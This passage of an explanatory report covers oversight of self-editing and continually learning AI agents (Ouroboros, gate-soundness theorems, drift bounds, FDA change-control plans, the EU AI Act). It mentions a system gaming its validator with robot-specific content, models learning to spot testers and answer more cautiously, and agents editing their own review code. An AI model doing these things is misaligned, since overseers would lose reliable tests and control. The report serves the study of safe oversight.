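*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent more freedom than Exo or the Infinity Machine does. The agent can rewrite its prompts, tools and core code, subject to a written constitution. It can't delete or demote five core principles, one of which affirms the operator's authority to shut down, roll back or replace the agent. A panel of language models reviews each edit against the constitution, and a program checks that the edit hasn't changed during the review.

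The longest-running public instance, Hope, had operated for 161 days by August 6, 2026. It had talked with about 3,600 people and made 1,085 changes to itself. Users could suggest changes, but Hope decided which to pursue. In the most recent period, the reviewers blocked 63.5% of its attempted edits. Hope did not resist a shutdown in any recorded episode. This is encouraging, but Hope is one agent with no comparison group. Ouroboros reached its high benchmark scores with self-editing switched off, so those scores don't show how months of editing affected Hope.

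Written principles depend on the reviewers who apply them, and Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that model reviewers may share the agent's blind spots. The review code is also part of the repository that the agent edits. Special guards write-protect it, but in the most permissive mode the agent may change even protected files if the reviewers agree.

Other controls are outside the agent. The agent can't raise its spending limit with its ordinary tools, and a separate supervisor program handles an emergency stop message before the agent processes it.

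Razzhigaev and colleagues also warn about agents that choose which model answers their requests. Switching to another provider can change how often the system refuses, how easily outsiders can manipulate it and what it costs, while its interface looks the same. A company that freezes its assistant's core model therefore has to protect both the model's weights and the setting that selects the model.

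| System | Main protected parts | What the agent can edit | What an edit has to pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Model weights, archive, choice of parents | Prompts, tools and workflow | The code runs and the agent can still edit code |
| Exo | History, stored versions, credentials, guardian | The rest of the harness, including its improvement strategy | The code builds, by default |
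| Infinity Machine | Scorers, hidden tests, archive, budget, gate | Prompts, tools, skills and its improvement procedure | File rules, two sets of tasks and a cost limit |
| Ouroboros | Core principles, spending limit, emergency stop | Prompts, tools and core code | Fixed checks and review by a panel of models |

### Whether a rule inside the program can hold

Could a developer skip the boundary and write the safety rule into the agent's own code? Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that no such rule is secure if the program can rewrite all of itself. In their model, a program $e$ contains a full description of itself and produces its next version in three steps:

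$$e' = M\big(V(f_T(e))\big)$$

Here $f_T$ simulates the program for at most $T$ steps, $V$ evaluates the result, and $M$ writes the modified code. All three are parts of the program. The paper's main theorem is that a finite series of such rewrites can turn any program of this kind into any source code. So every safety rule can be removed by some series of rewrites, and only a boundary outside the program can preserve the rule unconditionally.

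The proof supports less than this. It swaps in an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that works through all possible texts, and then a modifier that outputs the desired code, rather than following the rewrites that a given program would actually make. But under the paper's definitions, a program's $M$ and $V$ determine a single next version. If $M$ always returns the program unchanged, the program stays the same forever, along with any safety rule in it. The theorem is true only if something can replace $M$ and $V$. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent is another example of a program that could rewrite its goal but has no reason to.

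Still, a rule in code that the agent can edit lasts only as long as the agent chooses edits that leave it in place. In the expenses assistant, a language model would choose the edits after reading receipts and messages from employees. Nobody can currently prove that such a model will never propose removing a payment limit, so it still makes sense to enforce the limit outside the code the agent can edit.

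### What an automatic gate can certify

Any gate in the boundary has to tell good edits from bad ones. *The Self-Improvement Problem* calls a gate *sound* if it approves only improvements, and *complete* if it approves all of them. No automatic gate that always reaches a decision can be both sound and complete for every possible program.

The proof constructs a program that the gate must misjudge. Suppose the current program fails at some task, and someone proposes a replacement that first runs the gate on itself. If the gate approves the replacement, the replacement fails at the task, so approving it was a mistake because it is no better than the current program. If the gate rejects the replacement, it succeeds, so rejecting it was also a mistake.

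The proof is correct (the paper includes a computer-checked version), but it describes a worst case. It assumes that the proposed program can run the gate, and that the program's true quality depends on behavior with no time limit. It rules out only the combination of the two properties. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and a gate that requires a proof of improvement can be sound while accepting some edits. Choosing at random doesn't get around the limit. Hiding the gate makes the troublesome program harder for an agent to construct, but that program still exists, and the agent can learn about the gate from its decisions.

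The counterexample fails for real gates because they use tests with time limits, and a program can't run the whole gate within the time the gate allows it. For a finite number of proposals, a gate can test each one and identify those that improve the timed score.

The timed score can still rise while true performance falls. Suppose the company tests the expenses assistant on 100 claims and counts a decision only if it is correct and takes less than a minute. The first version decides every claim correctly but always takes longer than a minute, so it scores 0. Each update makes the assistant fast on one claim and wrong on another. After $i$ updates,

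$$\text{timed score} = i, \qquad \text{correct decisions} = 100 - i$$

After 50 updates, the timed score has risen from 0 to 50, while the number of correct decisions has fallen from 100 to 50. The gate approved every update, and no agent tried to deceive it. The paper recommends occasionally testing with a much longer time limit, which would expose the decline.

These theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, since a person isn't a program of the kind they cover. People don't necessarily judge edits more accurately, though.

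### When a fixed evaluator goes out of date

A protected evaluator can go out of date, just as a fixed reward model can. Krentsel and colleagues point out that new services and new user needs make benchmarks obsolete, and cite a study in which 75% of the teams interviewed tested their agents without any benchmark. Even a good benchmark can become too easy. According to Razzhigaev and colleagues, the verified version of SWE-bench, on which the Darwin Gödel Machine made its largest gain, no longer reliably separates the best coding systems from one another.

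*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a search in which the evaluator evolves together with the agents it scores. The scoring standard stays fixed within each period of the search, called an epoch, and can change between epochs, much as a developer might keep a reward model fixed during each round of training and then replace it. The resulting coding agents beat the baseline on both coding benchmarks. The paper also reports improvement at writing papers and proofs, which a fixed benchmark can't score directly.

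The coding result is easier to trust because anyone can check both the agent and its evaluator against the correct answers to the coding problems. For papers, there may be no such check to expose shortcuts that agents and evaluators have come to share. Keeping the standard fixed within each epoch makes that epoch's scores comparable, but doesn't ensure that the next standard is better. So when the hotel limit changes, the company should let finance staff correct the test claims rather than let the assistant work out new answers from its own decisions.

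Hyperagents, a 2026 system by a team that included two of the Darwin Gödel Machine's creators, lets agents rewrite the procedure that generates their edits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits Hyperagents with performance gains across several domains. A system can allow such rewriting without making its evaluator editable, as the Infinity Machine did when it borrowed the idea and kept its scorers protected.

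Yang and Xu tried something similar with their robot arm. Their system could rewrite the written method that told a language model how to propose new rules for the robot. In the first attempt, it filled the method with operating instructions for that particular robot, so the researchers added a check that banned robot-specific content. One rewritten method then passed the system's own validation, including its safety condition. In fresh runs, it produced better-performing rules than the original method, though three runs per method were too few to settle the comparison. On held-out tasks, the robot touched the table in two episodes under the new rules and in none under the original method's rules.

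## Testing and approving a system that is only partly frozen

Whoever approves a learning system has to decide which tests to repeat after each change. If the developer froze every part but one, testing only that part again misses changes in how the parts work together.

A *checksum* is a short code computed from the contents of a file. With a good modern method, any edit to the file will almost certainly change the code. If the expenses assistant's core model has the same checksum as in March, its weights are the same, and the March results from testing the model on its own still apply. But the model's inputs and how its outputs are used can still change, so only a test of the whole assistant can show that its decisions are the same, and only for the expense claims in the test.

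How much testing a freeze saves depends on where the change is. If the encoder is frozen, the company can reuse its stored features when changing a later part. If the company replaces the encoder, it has to run the whole assistant again, even though all the later parts are frozen. The freeze still helps explain any differences, since they must start with the encoder.

A company that rents its core model from a provider usually can't compute a checksum of the weights, so it has to trust the provider's version name.

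### A test plan for a new encoder

Suppose the company retrains the encoder on handwritten receipts and freezes everything else. It could test the new version in six steps:

1. Pause the nightly update job, save a copy of the assistant's notes, and confirm the checksums of all the other parts.
2. Test the new encoder alone on printed and handwritten receipts that were not in its training data.
3. Run the old assistant twice on 1,000 settled claims. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so some decisions may change even without an update.
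4. Run the new assistant on the same claims, with the payment tool connected to a dummy account. Compare the payments as well as the decisions.
5. Have finance staff review every claim whose decision changed.
6. Use the new version on a small share of real claims first, and keep the old one ready to restore.

Suppose the fourth step gives these results:

| Settled claims | Old version correct | New version correct | Newly correct | Newly wrong |
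| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 valid | 846 | 873 | 33 | 6 |
| 100 invalid | 95 | 88 | 1 | 8 |
| All 1,000 | 941 | 961 | 34 | 14 |

Accuracy rose from 94.1% to 96.1%, so the new version would pass a test of overall accuracy. But it would pay 12 invalid claims instead of 5. The company therefore needs a separate pass mark for invalid claims, and should set it before seeing the results.

In their review, the staff might find that the old encoder left smudged amounts blank, and that the workflow sends any claim with a blank field to a person. The new encoder guesses the amount, often correctly, so nobody looks at those claims any more. This would look like an improvement if the encoder were tested alone.

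A hundred invalid claims are also too few for a strong guarantee. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so even a perfect score on 100 invalid claims is compatible with an error rate of about 3%. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, the company would need about 300 invalid claims and no errors.

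The developers of Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, used similar safeguards for an update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the new version had to meet the original's targets for detecting the disease and for correctly ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers also compared the two versions on subgroups of patients to confirm that the new one was not meaningfully worse. The company could likewise keep all of each employee's receipts in either the training set or the test set, so that the encoder can't score well just by recognizing handwriting from its training data.

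### Why safety tests expire

This plan assumes the assistant doesn't change again after the test. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that safety test results go out of date when a deployed model keeps learning. Its hypothetical coding assistant gradually refuses fewer requests. Security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons might also teach it to exploit them, so an earlier finding that it had little ability to do so would no longer hold. It might also learn to recognize testers' systematic questions and answer them more cautiously than ordinary users' questions.

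More frequent testing could make this second problem worse, because a model that learns from its tests may learn to pass them rather than to be safe. Testing a copy and then deleting it would keep the original from learning from the tests, though it could still learn elsewhere what tests look like.

One proposal from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is a *drift bound*, a limit on how far a deployed model may move from the version that testers evaluated. Crossing it would trigger a new evaluation. With the drift measure $\Delta_t$, the share of old claims that the assistant now decides differently, the rule could be

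$$\text{re-evaluate if } \Delta_t > \varepsilon$$

As with nightly merges of an add-on, each night's version should be compared with the approved version. Suppose each nightly update changes the decision on another 0.2% of the old claims. After 30 nights the assistant would decide 6% of them differently, but a limit of 1% change per night would never trigger an evaluation. A limit of 2% change from the approved version would trigger one on the eleventh night.

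A single number can also hide the changes that matter most. The new encoder changed 48 decisions out of 1,000, so it would pass a 5% limit, even though eight of those changes caused invalid claims to be paid. The company could set a much lower limit for that kind of change. A drift bound also can't detect a change that the test claims don't bring out, such as a new skill at exploiting software.

The proposals also include detailed logs of what a model learns after deployment. Investigators could use these logs after an accident to work out whether the original training or later learning was responsible. Regulators might also replace one-time approval with continuous monitoring.

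Another proposal is to separate stable components, which hold the safety behavior, from plastic ones, which learn. Current models have no such separation, because the same weights support both safety and other abilities. Lee and colleagues found that freezing the layers that seem to carry refusal doesn't reliably create this separation.

Testers might instead look inside the model after every update to check whether the mechanisms behind refusal still exist. If they knew the 50 internal features that implement refusal, they could check those rather than sample from an enormous number of possible prompts, and might notice damage before behavior changed. The tools for this don't exist yet. They would also have to follow the mechanism all the way to the output, since a model can stop refusing harmful requests while still internally recognizing that they are harmful. The Oxford Martin AI Governance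 Initiative acknowledges that none of its proposed policies is fully developed.

### Testing the path as well as the snapshot

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in their 2026 position paper, *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, that testers should study how a system's behavior can develop as it learns, not just the version at release. They include learning within a conversation and through stored notes, neither of which changes any weights, so a system with a frozen core model may need such testing too.

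Ideally, testers would check the system after every update. The company could do that if one nightly job updated an assistant that everyone shares. But if the assistant kept separate notes for each of 5,000 employees, there would be 5,000 versions to test every night. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider exhaustive testing infeasible for general-purpose systems that adapt often and differently to each user.

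They propose two tools instead. The first is a sandbox in which copies of the system learn from long series of interactions with simulated users who react to what the copies do. At regular intervals, the sandbox pauses learning and runs the usual tests. The company could put 50 copies of the assistant through a simulated year, some with honest employees and others with employees who dispute every rejection. It would then see how many copies start paying padded claims, and after how many disputes.

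The second tool is a monitor trained on these simulated histories to predict how a deployed copy will change. It would use the assistant's current state and upcoming inputs to estimate the chance of an undesirable change early enough for someone to intervene. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model that predicts how a language model's behavior shifts as evidence accumulates within a conversation, but they don't test a monitor for longer-term learning.

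Prediction may fail if small differences grow. In the simplest case, one number $z$ describes the system's state, and each update multiplies it by $k$ and adds the new experience $x_t$:

$$z_{t+1} = k z_t + x_t$$

If two copies start $\delta$ apart and have the same experiences, they are $k^n\delta$ apart after $n$ updates. After 30 updates, a difference of 0.01 grows to about 2.4 if $k = 1.2$ and almost disappears if $k = 0.8$.

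Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore suggest designing *contractive* update rules, which bring nearby states closer together, as $k = 0.8$ does. A learner made very predictable in this way may also forget what it is taught. In this simple model, the effect of each lesson shrinks at the same rate as the gap between states, so after 30 more updates only 0.12% of a correction's original effect would remain.

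A system may also have several stable patterns of behavior, and the sandbox may find only some of them. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent collapsed too late for a 50-round test to detect. Testing can show in a single run that a system can go wrong, but it can't rule that out, however many runs go well.

For this reason, Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest limiting how much experience a system can accumulate before its predictions become unreliable, and pausing or reversing learning when the monitor detects that the system has become less predictable. They leave open how regulation could make developers do this.

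### Locked and adaptive medical devices

Medical regulators already approve products that will change later. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) 2019 discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* calls an algorithm *locked* if it gives the same result each time it receives the same input and doesn't change with use. An *adaptive* algorithm changes its behavior through a defined learning process, so the same scan may get a different result after an update. When the FDA published its final guidance on changes to AI devices in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were locked.

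Manufacturers can still update a locked device, but a significant change generally needs a new submission to FDA. A *predetermined change control plan* lets them get specific future changes approved in advance. Congress authorized such plans in December 2022. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan have three parts. The last column of the table applies them to the expenses assistant, which is not a medical device.

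| Part of the plan | Contents | Example for the assistant's encoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, how often it will happen, whether software makes it automatically, and whether all copies change alike | Retrain every three months on new receipts, with the same version for every office |
| Modification protocol | Procedures for data, retraining, testing and release, with pass marks set in advance | Test on other employees' receipts, and pay no more invalid claims than the approved version |
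| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all changes together, and how the tests limit the risks | Check whether new readings affect which claims go to a person |

In the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff explained that the impact assessment should discuss effects on the device's other software functions and hardware, as well as on the function that changes. In effect, they ask manufacturers to consider how a change could affect the parts that stay fixed.

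The webinar also gives the hypothetical example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows retraining to make detection faster, as long as accuracy doesn't fall below a set level. A retrained version that works 20% faster with equivalent accuracy needs no new submission, but a version for a different dose of the imaging drug needs one because the plan doesn't mention that change.

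Under this kind of approval, the model's weights can change, but the update procedure and pass marks stay fixed. A manufacturer will generally need a new submission to change the plan itself, and will probably need one to release a planned change that fails its tests.

One device with a plan is Caption Health's software, which FDA authorized on February 24, 2023. It estimates ejection fraction, the share of blood that a heart chamber pumps out with each beat. Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) contains the June 17, 2026 order that added this type of device to the regulations. Manufacturers must document the planned changes and how they will test them, and assess the risks. Their test data must be independent of the training data and include enough cases from important subgroups.

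The label must disclose the plan, describe the changes made so far, give a version history and explain how users will learn of new changes. One risk FDA lists is that users misunderstand a change in the device's inputs or performance and so treat a patient incorrectly. Finance staff could have a similar problem if they have learned which mistakes the old encoder makes and nobody tells them it has been replaced.

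The guidance also covers updates that software makes automatically, without human review. The FDA will consider plans for such updates, but warns that the updates add complexity and suggests clear limits on how far they can go. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not permit unrestricted autonomous learning or model replacement.

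Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 of 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025. The plans are optional, and the researchers couldn't identify what was discouraging manufacturers. There is therefore little experience yet of how well advance approval works over many updates.

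### Changes fixed in advance under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a *conformity assessment*, a check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, before the system goes into use. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is roughly a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes are exempt if the provider defined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A system that keeps learning can therefore stay approved while it changes in the ways its provider described.

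The Act doesn't specify how detailed that description must be. A provider could list the data, retraining method and pass marks, as in an FDA plan, or just write that the system will improve from users' feedback. The second description would give an assessor almost nothing to test, but it's unclear whether it would satisfy the Act.

Most of the obligations for high-risk systems don't apply yet because an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives August 2, 2028 as the new date for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

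An assistant that only processes expense claims may not count as high-risk. That would be much harder to argue if the company also used the assistant's fraud scores to discipline employees, even if no part of the assistant changed.
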